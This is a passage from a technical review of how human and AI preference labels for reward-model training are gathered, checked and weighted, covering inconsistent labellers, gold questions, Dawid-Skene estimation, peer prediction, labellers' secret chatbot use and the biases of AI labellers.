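| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
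| Constructed preference: a judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: a failure of the task, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

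Ghafouri and colleagues assigned categories based on the scores, the type of content, the quality of the answer, whether criteria conflicted and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they assigned the categories partly by content. They acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking. They also studied only inconsistent scores, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

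The 44 cases also fit poorly with the paper's emphasis on value judgements. Only four were value-laden, and all 25 non-attitudes concerned generic or factual exchanges. None of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content was a non-attitude.

Inattention could explain some of these cases. One person gave the same accurate answer about geocaching scores of 89 and 15, perhaps because they skimmed it on one of the two occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although someone who passes an attention check can still lose concentration on a greeting.

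In the paper, removing labellers with high inconsistency changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, the team measured inconsistency without repeated items, by dividing the variance of each labeller's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. But variance within a theme can also come from differences between the prompts, as when someone scores a mild privacy question 5 and a stalking request 95. Labellers below the median on this measure also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the group stricter. The 18.6% shows how much the labels depend on who stays in the group, not whether the new labels are better.

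Labellers' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem through recruitment. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency improves a reward model.

### Noise or plural values

Reward-model training usually treats a dissenting vote as noise. Some methods also estimate how noisy each labeller is. *RE-PO* (2025) learned a reliability value for each of the 227 labellers in MultiPref and reported better results than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge. The best argument for this approach is that a developer who preserves every disagreement also preserves mistakes, such as votes from people who misread the question.

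The opposing view is that averaging erases information about what people want. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that discarding disagreement as error hides the range of human values, and calls on developers to release each labeller's labels. PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is often cited in support of this view. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that preferences are subjective and depend on context.

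*Diverging Preferences* shows that a reward model trained on averaged scores can rate two answers almost as far apart when labellers disagree about which is better as when they agree. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on the better answer, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

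Chua and colleagues tried to measure the loss directly. They asked 20 Malaysians whether AI answers to questions about local life were acceptable, with three answers per prompt and three people judging each. Participants could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people, and training towards a single winner would discard all but one of them. In the paper's opening example, such training keeps 1957, the year of Malaysia's independence, and loses 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

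The 79% alone is no evidence of distinct viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some accepted an answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and office norms. The study trained no reward model and doesn't claim that 20 people represent Malaysia.

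Ghafouri and colleagues object both to estimating how reliably labellers report their preferences and to modelling plural values, because both approaches assume that each labeller has a preference. That assumption doesn't fit someone who scores the same greeting 10 and 100.

Those who treat disagreement as noise can best reply that a labeller's inconsistent answers still contain information. Someone who chooses A in three out of four showings has a weak preference for A, which a probabilistic model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but not when answers follow irrelevant features such as wording or order, because collecting more votes under the same wording won't remove its influence. Defenders of plural values can point out that unsettled views still count as views, and that the 44 cases included no non-attitudes on value-laden content, where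 plural values matter most.

A dataset can contain greetings, factual mistakes and political questions. No single approach suits all of these, so developers have to choose an approach for each type of item.

### Keeping divided votes in the training data

A developer can train on vote shares instead of a single winner, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does. If three of four labellers choose A, the target is 0.75, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the loss is lowest when A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, above B. With a majority label, the target is 1 and training keeps pushing the scores apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a labeller's tie as half a vote for each answer, but it discards comparisons that split exactly evenly, which are among the clearest examples of divided opinion.

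RLHF greatly amplifies even a modest gap between scores, so a split among labellers that the reward model preserves is still lost in the language model. A developer who wants to respect the minority also has to change how the language model behaves, for instance by having it ask how much detail the user wants.

### How the task affects disagreement

Some disagreement comes from the format of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge their 720 items in two tasks at different times. In one, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between two answers and said how much better their choice was. Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, so the study doesn't support the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable labels.

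The two formats often produced different labels, though. The preferred answer implied by a person's single ratings matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate option. The items with large disagreements also differed between formats, with an overlap of just 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. But each item had only two labels per format, so many of the large disagreements could be due to chance, which would also reduce the overlap. Before calling an item ambiguous, a developer should check that new labellers disagree about it too.

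Unfamiliar software may affect agreement. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained labellers at Google a new interface that let them highlight words. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The task had also changed, from choosing the best summary to ranking several, so the interface may not have caused the fall. Agreement was also related to how often labellers changed their top choice before submitting, so recording those changes is an easy way to find difficult items.

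### Training only on items with high agreement

Developers can keep only the items on which labellers agree, without working out why they disagree on the rest. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tried this on three simulated control tasks (standing, walking and running), but it didn't meaningfully improve performance.

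More recent studies of language models report gains from filtering, but they filter by a model's judgement instead of agreement among people. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled pairs of answers to train a larger model. Training on only the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about gave a score of 70.0 on the paper's automatic measure of quality, compared with 66.7 for all its labels and 65.7 for human labels.

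*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also reports better results from keeping pairs that a reward model learned easily. The pairs on which its predictions wavered included some that people find hard to tell apart. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) removed pairs in which the human label contradicted an existing reward model's scores. Removing them helped, but made little difference when a stronger penalty kept the language model close to its starting point.

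How well such a filter works depends on its reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people agreed with a pair of reward models on 86% of the labels the pair kept and 92% of those it reversed. With one older reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%. Even a good filter can remove a minority's view along with the errors, because a reward model that has learned the majority's preferences will mark both as wrong. If the automatic judge also favours the majority's preferences, it will score this loss as an improvement.

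High agreement within one group of labellers doesn't show that everyone agrees. *Whose Gold?* examined 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still disagreed on a substantial share of them.

A developer can test a filter by training one reward model on the filtered data and another on a random sample of the same size. The developer then compares how accurately the two models predict new, unfiltered labels, scoring disputed and undisputed items separately. If the model trained on filtered data is more accurate only on undisputed items, the filter has probably removed opinions as well as mistakes.

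### Choosing a remedy

Developers should change the instructions if a new version raises agreement in a side-by-side trial, or if labellers agree about accuracy and tone but not about what is "helpful". They should then relabel the affected items, because the labellers were answering a different question when they first voted.

More labels help when the instructions are clear but there are too few votes to show which response most labellers prefer. Close comparisons need many labels. If 60% of labellers would choose A, a majority of five independent labellers picks A only 68% of the time. When the question has a factual answer, paying an expert is often a better use of the money.

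If labellers understand the question the same way and repeat their choices after a delay and under different wording, but still disagree, developers should keep the distribution of opinions by storing each person's vote as well as the average.

Developers should never discard a label just because labellers disagree. They should discard one only if the item is broken, if people's repeated choices on it are no more consistent than chance, or if there is separate evidence that the labeller wasn't reading. They should keep the discarded labels and the reason for each outside the training set, so that an auditor can check whether one group's opinions were removed more often than another's.

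## Checking individual labellers and acting on the results

To find out whether a labeller is careless, confused or dishonest, a developer has to check that person's own work, because a split vote doesn't show that either labeller did a bad job. The table lists seven checks, roughly in the order a labeller meets them.

| Check | What it can catch | How to pass without doing the work |
|---|---|---|
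| Entry test | Weak language skills or subject knowledge | Get help from a friend or a chatbot, or make an effort only once |
| Calibration round | Misread instructions | Repeat the reasons that the trainer accepted |
| Gold questions | Random clicking, serious misunderstanding | Recognise the questions or share the answers |
| Repeated items | Random clicking, shifting standards | Follow a fixed habit, such as picking the longer answer |
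| Time per task | Labels made faster than anyone can read | Leave the window open before clicking |
| Agreement with peers | Choices that resemble nobody else's | Guess what most people would pick |
| Expert review | Errors that take knowledge to spot | Take care only over items likely to be reviewed |

Some entry tests have little to do with labelling. The news site bianet describes interviews in which an AI avatar assesses applicants partly on cadence and pacing, and applicants ask on Reddit how to get through them. A short batch of real comparisons with known answers would be a better test.

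In a calibration round, new labellers judge the same 20 or 30 comparisons alone, then see the reference verdicts and discuss the comparisons they got wrong. If most of them get the same comparison wrong, the problem is probably in the instructions or the reference verdict. They then judge a second batch without discussion, which shows who can apply the instructions unaided.

Time per task is easy to record but also easy to misinterpret. Two answers of 400 words each take more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a labeller who chooses in 20 seconds hasn't read both in full. The choice may still be right, for example if one answer is in the wrong language. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, since the labeller may have been away from the task.

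### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work. Suppose a developer requires at least 16 right answers out of 20. A labeller whose true accuracy is p gets exactly k right with probability

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 20. Adding this up for k from 16 to 20 gives the chance of passing. It is 83% for a labeller with 85% accuracy, so the rule wrongly flags 17% of such people. It also passes 5% of those whose true accuracy is only 60%.

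| Rule | Wrongly flags at 85% accuracy | Passes at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 out of 20 | 17.0% | 5.1% |
| 32 out of 40 | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| 30 out of 40 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 74 out of 100 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 16 out of 20, with one retake on new questions | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| 16 out of 20, otherwise 20 more and 30 out of 40 overall | 2.4% | 7.0% |

Doubling the number of questions while keeping the pass mark at 80% mainly catches more weak labellers. It does little for good ones, because 80% is so close to their true accuracy. The last rule in the table protects good labellers almost as well as a long test and takes fewer questions, because five out of six finish after the first 20. A simple retake is worse, since it nearly doubles a weak labeller's chance of passing.

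These error rates matter more when bad labellers are rare. If 190 of 200 labellers have 85% accuracy and 10 have 60%, the 16-out-of-20 rule flags about 32 of the good ones and 9 or 10 of the bad ones, so more than three-quarters of the people it flags are good. With the two-stage rule in the last row, about a third of those flagged are good. Repeated testing flags more good labellers. Someone with 85% accuracy who takes the 20-question test every month has an 89% chance of failing at least once in a year.

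Easier questions reduce false alarms. If careful labellers get 95% of the gold questions right, the 16-out-of-20 rule flags 0.3% of those labellers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions that have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they pick the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They suggest that experts then remove unsuitable questions.

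An experiment with 90 people recruited through the research platform Prolific compared these questions with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". People who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than people who missed at least one. The gap was wider for the realistic questions, so they better distinguished good labellers from poor ones.

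Easy questions mostly test attention, so a labeller can pass them all and still be bad at close calls. If the reward model that selected the questions favours long answers, someone who always picks the longer answer may pass too. Errors in the answer key make labellers look less accurate than they are. If 5% of the key is wrong, a labeller with 85% accuracy appears to have 81.5%, and the 20-question rule flags 31% of such labellers instead of 17%. A question that good labellers often miss probably needs to be given a new answer or removed.

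Labellers can identify gold questions by comparing the items they have seen. If each ordinary item goes to only one person, an item that two labellers remember is probably a test. Two people who each see 20 gold questions from a pool of 30 will have about 13 in common, but they will usually have none in common if the pool has 1,000. The overlap sample that developers use to measure agreement makes gold questions harder to identify, because it gives labellers shared items that aren't tests.

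Many developers pay a bonus for passing a check on gold questions, which encourages labellers to do just enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a labeller who weighs the bonus against the effort. As the number of gold questions n grows, the developer's loss from not seeing the labeller's effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so four times as many questions cut it by a little more than half. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find that if pay instead rises steadily with the measured score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it by three-quarters. Both results assume that labellers dislike risk and respond precisely to incentives, but they support paying on a sliding scale, which leaves no pass mark to aim for.

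### Repeated items and expert review

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two ways of detecting carelessness. In their model, a labeller reads a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The rate at which that labeller agrees with an expert, or with their own earlier choice, is

agreement = 1/2 + η × (agreement of a fully careful labeller − 1/2)

Suppose a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 70% of the time, because many comparisons are matters of taste. A labeller who reads 95% of items and guesses at random on the rest then agrees with the expert 69% of the time, and one who reads 80% agrees 66% of the time. Under the normal approximation, telling these two labellers apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 2,600 expert reviews per labeller.

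If a fully careful labeller repeats their own choice 95% of the time, the same two people would repeat theirs on about 93% and 86% of items. About 220 repeats would then be enough to tell them apart.

The paper's calculations use four preference datasets. On the three with many close comparisons, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 expert-checked items per labeller. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, a company could end up paying both the labeller and an expert for much of the same work, and it might do as well to hire experts to do the labelling.

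The model overstates how well repeats catch careless labellers, though, because it assumes that carelessness is random. A labeller who follows a fixed habit gets a perfect score, and so does one who asks a chatbot that gives the same verdict each time. A developer can look for such habits by recording how often each labeller picks the longer answer or the one on the left. If most people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and one person does so 95% of the time, an expert should read some of that person's work.

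Expert time is best used on cases like this and on questions of fact. An expert can establish that boiling water doesn't remove lead, but an expert's preference for a short answer is just another opinion. Experts have more information to work with when labellers explain their labels in writing. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about AI agents and private information, every label came with a free-text explanation that had to meet a minimum length.

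Asking a labeller afterwards why they made a choice is less useful. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the experimenter secretly swapped participants' recorded preferences, and the participants did not notice 91% of the swaps. So a labeller who gives a confused explanation of a label from last month isn't necessarily hiding anything.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

When several people label the same items, a developer can estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses that guess to estimate each labeller's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

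Here three invented labellers judge six comparisons. The last three columns give the estimated probability that A is the better answer.

| Item | Ada | Ben | Cara | First guess | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 5 | A | B | A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
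| 6 | A | B | B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

1. The first guess is the share of votes for A, so item 3 starts at 0.67.
2. Each labeller's accuracy is the average probability of the answers that they gave. For Ada this is (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.33) / 6, or 72%. Ben also gets 72%, and Cara gets 67%.
3. Accuracy becomes odds. Ada's are 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6 to 1, Ben's are the same and Cara's are 2 to 1. On item 3, Ada and Ben chose A and Cara chose B, so the odds for A are 2.6 × 2.6 / 2, or about 3.4 to 1. That is a probability of 0.77.
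4. The new probabilities give new accuracies, and so on. After about ten rounds, Ada and Ben settle at 79% and Cara at 50%, which is no better than a coin.

A majority vote would choose A on item 5 and B on item 6. In both cases Cara casts the deciding vote, and since the model finds that her votes carry no information, it leaves both items at 50-50. (Six items are far too few to judge anyone. The example also assumes that A and B are equally common and that each labeller is equally accurate on both. The full model estimates how common each label is and gives each labeller separate error rates for each true label. This matters when someone misses half of the harmful answers but almost never raises a false alarm.)

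The method assumes that labellers make their errors independently, and the table can't show whether they do. Ada and Ben may often just pick the longer answer, while only Cara reads the answers. They would still agree with each other more than with her, so the model would still estimate that they are accurate and she is useless. The same would happen if they consulted the same chatbot. Adding gold questions, with their probabilities fixed at the known answers, makes this mistake less likely, because Ada's and Ben's estimated accuracy would fall whenever they picked a longer answer that was wrong.

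The model also assumes that every item has a true label. On questions of taste, it assigns a high error rate to labellers with minority preferences, so developers shouldn't use it to judge labellers on such items.

### Paying for answers that predict a colleague's

Peer prediction uses agreement to set pay. It rewards a labeller for answers that help predict a colleague's, so it doesn't need known correct answers either. One simple rule pays the labeller 10 cents if the two agree on a comparison they both judged, then deducts 10 cents if the labeller's answer on another comparison matches the colleague's answer on a third, unrelated one.

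The deduction removes the reward for chance matches. Two labellers who agree on 73% of shared comparisons, and would agree on 51.4% by chance, earn an average of 7.3 − 5.14 = 2.16 cents per round. This is the numerator of Cohen's kappa multiplied by the payment per match. Someone who clicks randomly or always picks A agrees with the other labeller equally often on shared and unrelated comparisons, so they earn nothing on average.

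Labellers can defeat this payment rule by colluding. If a group agrees always to pick the longer answer, its members match on every shared comparison but on only half of the unrelated ones, provided the longer answer is A half the time. Each member then earns 5 cents per round, more than double the honest rate, without reading the answers. Proofs that honesty pays best under rules of this kind assume that labellers' choices can depend only on their judgement, but labellers can also see how long each answer is and choose by that.

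Earlier rules of this type assume that tasks are interchangeable. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) points out that this assumption does not suit preference comparisons, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C probably also prefers A to C. The paper proposes a rule that scores three linked comparisons together.

The evidence on peer prediction with real workers is discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which participants played repeatedly and could see what each outcome would pay. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, and they were less honest than people who had no financial reason to be truthful. A developer who tries peer prediction should keep the bonus small and check the results against gold questions.

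### Labellers who use AI

A labeller who pastes both answers into a chatbot can do well on all of these checks. The chatbot's choices match most gold answers, stay consistent when a comparison is repeated, and agree with those of other labellers who use the same chatbot. The developer is then paying for human judgement but getting AI feedback from an unknown model.

Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI to do their work. Its strongest evidence is a set of internal documents. One tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. It also tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell labellers why they suspect AI, since that would make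 AI use easier to hide.

The claims about how often this happens come from anonymous contractors. Two of the three working on OpenAI projects said people had lost their jobs over it, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. It gave no numbers, so the article shows that removals happen but not how common AI use is.

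*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) notes that published estimates of AI use on platforms where many researchers recruit range from 0% to 35%. The researchers matched 712,930 Prolific submissions from between December 2022 and February 2026 with ChatGPT histories that 408 weekly users had donated, rather than guessing from writing style. They found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and concentrated, and that requesters routinely approved them. However, ChatGPT histories don't show use of other chatbots, and people who donate their histories may have less to hide.

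The platform seems to matter a great deal. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk and flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). With only 50 people, the true Prolific rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Everyone had an approval rate above 98%, so a good record on the platform did not rule out being flagged. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

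Most of this evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks, which leave more traces than a click on A or B, but detection is mostly guesswork even there. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about tasks with written responses. Of the 100 who had run such studies, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Only five used automated detectors, and nine were told by the workers themselves.

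In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Chatbots have since become better at reading screenshots, so disabling copy and paste has probably lost some of its effect.

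A developer can also write gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong. A labeller who makes several of the same unusual mistakes as one chatbot is worth checking, although people can share a chatbot's misconceptions. *PrivacyAlign* instead provided AI help to its labellers, who first committed to a verdict, then saw an AI-written comparison of the two answers and could revise their verdict. A developer that stores both verdicts can see how far the AI changed labellers' minds.

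### One labeller choosing the worst answer

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and claimed to have sabotaged the work. The contractor said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Nobody has confirmed the account, and the article doesn't link it to OpenAI.

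Gold questions easily catch crude sabotage. Suppose a labeller who could be right 85% of the time picks at random on half the items and chooses the answer they think is worse on the other half. Their accuracy is about 33%, so they will almost never get 16 out of 20 gold questions right. If a labeller is reliably wrong, the Dawid-Skene model learns to count their vote for one answer as evidence for the other.

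A saboteur who reverses only one label in 20 is much harder to detect. They score 81.5%, the same as an honest labeller marked against an answer key with 5% errors, and the 20-question rule flags either 31% of the time. Gold questions on other topics don't catch someone who lies about only one, like the kettle firm that wants models to recommend boiling. Gold questions therefore need to cover subjects where a labeller might gain from lying.

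The contractor is reasonable to doubt that they could have much effect on a large, mixed dataset. Wu found that between one-sixth and one-third of the labels had to be corrupted to halve the reward signal in reward models with up to 2 billion parameters. If 300 labellers share the work equally, each supplies a third of one per cent of the labels. But workloads aren't always equal, and a labeller who supplies a quarter of the labels in Polish, or on water safety, is well within Wu's range for that part of the data. Developers should cap each labeller's share of every language and topic, as well as of the whole dataset.

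### From a flag to a decision

When a labeller fails a check, the developer should look further and choose a response based on what the errors have in common and how strong the evidence is. If most of the mistakes involve one rule, retraining and a fresh set of gold questions may be enough. If accuracy is mediocre on all the rules, the developer can keep the labels but give them less weight. One suitable weight, from the Dawid-Skene calculation, is ln(a / (1 − a)) for accuracy a, which is 1.73 at 85%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. A vote from a labeller with 85% accuracy then counts about four times as much as a vote from one with 60%.

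The labeller's earlier work also needs checking, because the problem probably began before the check that found it. The developer can draw a random sample of 50 labels made since the last check the labeller passed and have other people relabel those items. If they reverse more of the choices than they would for an average colleague, all of the work from that period needs relabelling.

Removal makes sense for deliberate deception, or for random clicking that continues after a warning. In *PrivacyAlign*, people manually reviewed labellers with many flags before removing anyone and deleting all of that person's labels. Other researchers have acted on weaker evidence. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI-generated responses, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, mostly based on clues that the paper calls subjective or unverifiable.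 Another 13 took no action against anyone.

Wrongly removing a labeller is unfair to them and bad for the data. It discards good labels and teaches the remaining labellers to guess what the reviewer wants. If labellers are flagged for disagreeing with their peers, wrongful removal most affects people with unusual but sincere opinions.

Workers' accounts suggest that some quality problems begin with the employer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. Only 14% said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. Of the 69% who had to meet average task times, more than half said the times were often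 too short for accurate work. One rater said they had five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours.

The survey didn't measure anyone's accuracy, but such conditions would probably affect labels. More than 60% of respondents said that they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short. Skipping hard comparisons leaves a larger share of easy ones in the dataset, and labellers who don't skip them have to rush. A communications specialist anonymously told bianet that her client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns, while the grading rules kept changing. Under those rules, a labeller who stops to check a claim about lead loses money, while a colleague who rushes looks efficient in the time log. A developer can measure the effect by giving a random half of its labellers more paid time and comparing the two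 groups' scores on gold questions.

Appeals processes are often weak or missing. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker described going three months without work after what appeared to be an automated flag, and being reinstated only when a manager stepped in. Another said a reviewer without the relevant expertise had marked down their work in their own field, and that managers tended to answer appeals by telling people to raise their average by doing more tasks.

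Developers have a reason not to explain flags, since an explanation can reveal how the checks work. The reviewers' document that Cox obtained gives this reason. But a labeller who doesn't know which answers were flagged can't point out that the answer key was wrong. The developer can solve this by showing the labeller the failed gold questions and then retiring them, which uses up a few questions per appeal. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision should then judge the disputed answers while the labeller stays on the payroll.

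## Checking AI labellers

A developer can test an AI labeller directly, unlike a chatbot that contractors consult in secret. Testing is important because one model usually labels the whole dataset and can repeat the same mistake throughout.

### How an AI labeller works

The developer writes a prompt that contains the user's question, the answers to judge, the standard to apply and the labels to choose from. The standard may be a set of general principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), or a detailed rubric. Granqvist and colleagues used a rubric to judge an AI assistant for drug discovery at AstraZeneca. For example, the labeller rates how much of the required information an answer contains as "not complete", "partially complete" or "complete". The labeller is also told which tools the assistant should have used, and gives a short reason for each label.

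The simplest way to get a label from an AI labeller is to read its written choice, but its probabilities carry more information if the developer can see them. Suppose the labeller gives "A" a probability of 0.60 as its next word and "B" a probability of 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The developer can record a vote for A or train the reward model towards 0.75. Anthropic used the second method in Constitutional AI. The 0.75 is only the labeller's estimate, so the developer has to check whether people choose A in about three out of four such cases.

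Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried a method that needs no judging prompt. They calculated the probability a model assigned to the full text of each answer and counted the more probable answer as preferred. These labels matched human labels better than those they got by asking models directly. The correlation between the directly requested labels and human labels was 0.20 to 0.25 at best. But none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people rose with model size, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

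Interest in AI labellers grew after Lee and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that people liked summaries from models trained with RLAIF about as much as those from models trained with RLHF. More recent tests show that the result depends heavily on the task.

### Four measurements that are easy to confuse

| Measurement | How to take it | What a high figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the same prompt several times | The same mistake every time |
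| Stability under swapping | Show the two answers in both orders | Any bias unrelated to order |
| Agreement with other AI models | Give the items to different models | Mistakes the models share |
| Agreement with people | Compare with human labels on a random sample | Mistakes people share with the model |

An AI labeller that always picks the longer answer gets perfect scores for repeatability, for stability when the answers are swapped, and for agreement with any other model that has the same habit. Only comparing it with people reveals the problem. If people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, the labeller matches them on 60% of comparisons, whereas a second person might match them on 73%.

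The drug discovery study shows a milder version of this with real models. Granqvist and colleagues ran each AI labeller on 30 questions. Fleiss' kappa across the three runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. The five human experts were less consistent, with a weighted kappa of 0.69 on five repeated questions.

Gemini's remaining disagreements with the experts were mostly in the same direction on a given criterion. It was stricter about completeness in all seven cases where it differed from their majority vote, and more generous about clarity in all four. If the direction were random, all seven would fall on the same side about 1.6% of the time and all four 12.5% of the time, so the evidence of bias is much stronger for completeness. Running Gemini again wouldn't correct this kind of bias.

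Gemini may not have been wrong. In four of the seven cases, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column. In two of those four, an expert had noted the same omission but still called the answer complete. Gemini was applying the wording of the instructions, while the experts judged whether the answer was useful. The developer has to decide which standard it wants and rewrite the rubric to match.

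### Why five AI labellers may count as one and a half

Averaging several labellers helps when their errors cancel out. If the errors of n labellers are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, the average is only as precise as the average of this many independent labellers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five labellers with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent labellers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Copies of one model that always give the same label have a correlation of 1, so a thousand of them count as one labeller.

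A developer can estimate r from an audit. If two labellers choose between two answers and are each right with probability a, then:

r = (agreement − a² − (1 − a)²) / (2a(1 − a))

Two models that are each right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of comparisons if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 85%, the correlation between their errors, r, is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.6.

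Results from Dsouza and Kovatchev allow a rough estimate for real models. The weighted kappa was 0.75 between the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies, and above 0.8 for every other pair they compared. People's labels in the study's two task formats had a correlation of 0.55 with each other, and the models agreed with people less than that. If two models' labels have a correlation of m with each other and c with human labels, the parts that the human labels don't explain have a correlation of (m − c²) / (1 − c²). This is 0.64 when m is 0.75 and c is 0.55, and a lower c makes it higher. Some of this correlation comes from noise in the human labels, since only two people judged each item. Correcting for the noise with the Spearman-Brown formula lowers the estimate to about 0.5, at which five models count as 1.7 independent ones.

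Combining AI labels has brought modest gains. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could stand in for a human labeller on up to 20 datasets each. The models passed in 35.3% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 41.3% with a majority vote over several prompts.

### Position, length and related models

An AI labeller may favour whichever answer comes first. For example, if it gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second, it would pick the first answer both times. Averaging over the two orders gives A a probability of 0.60. This removes most of the advantage of coming first but doubles the number of calls to the model.

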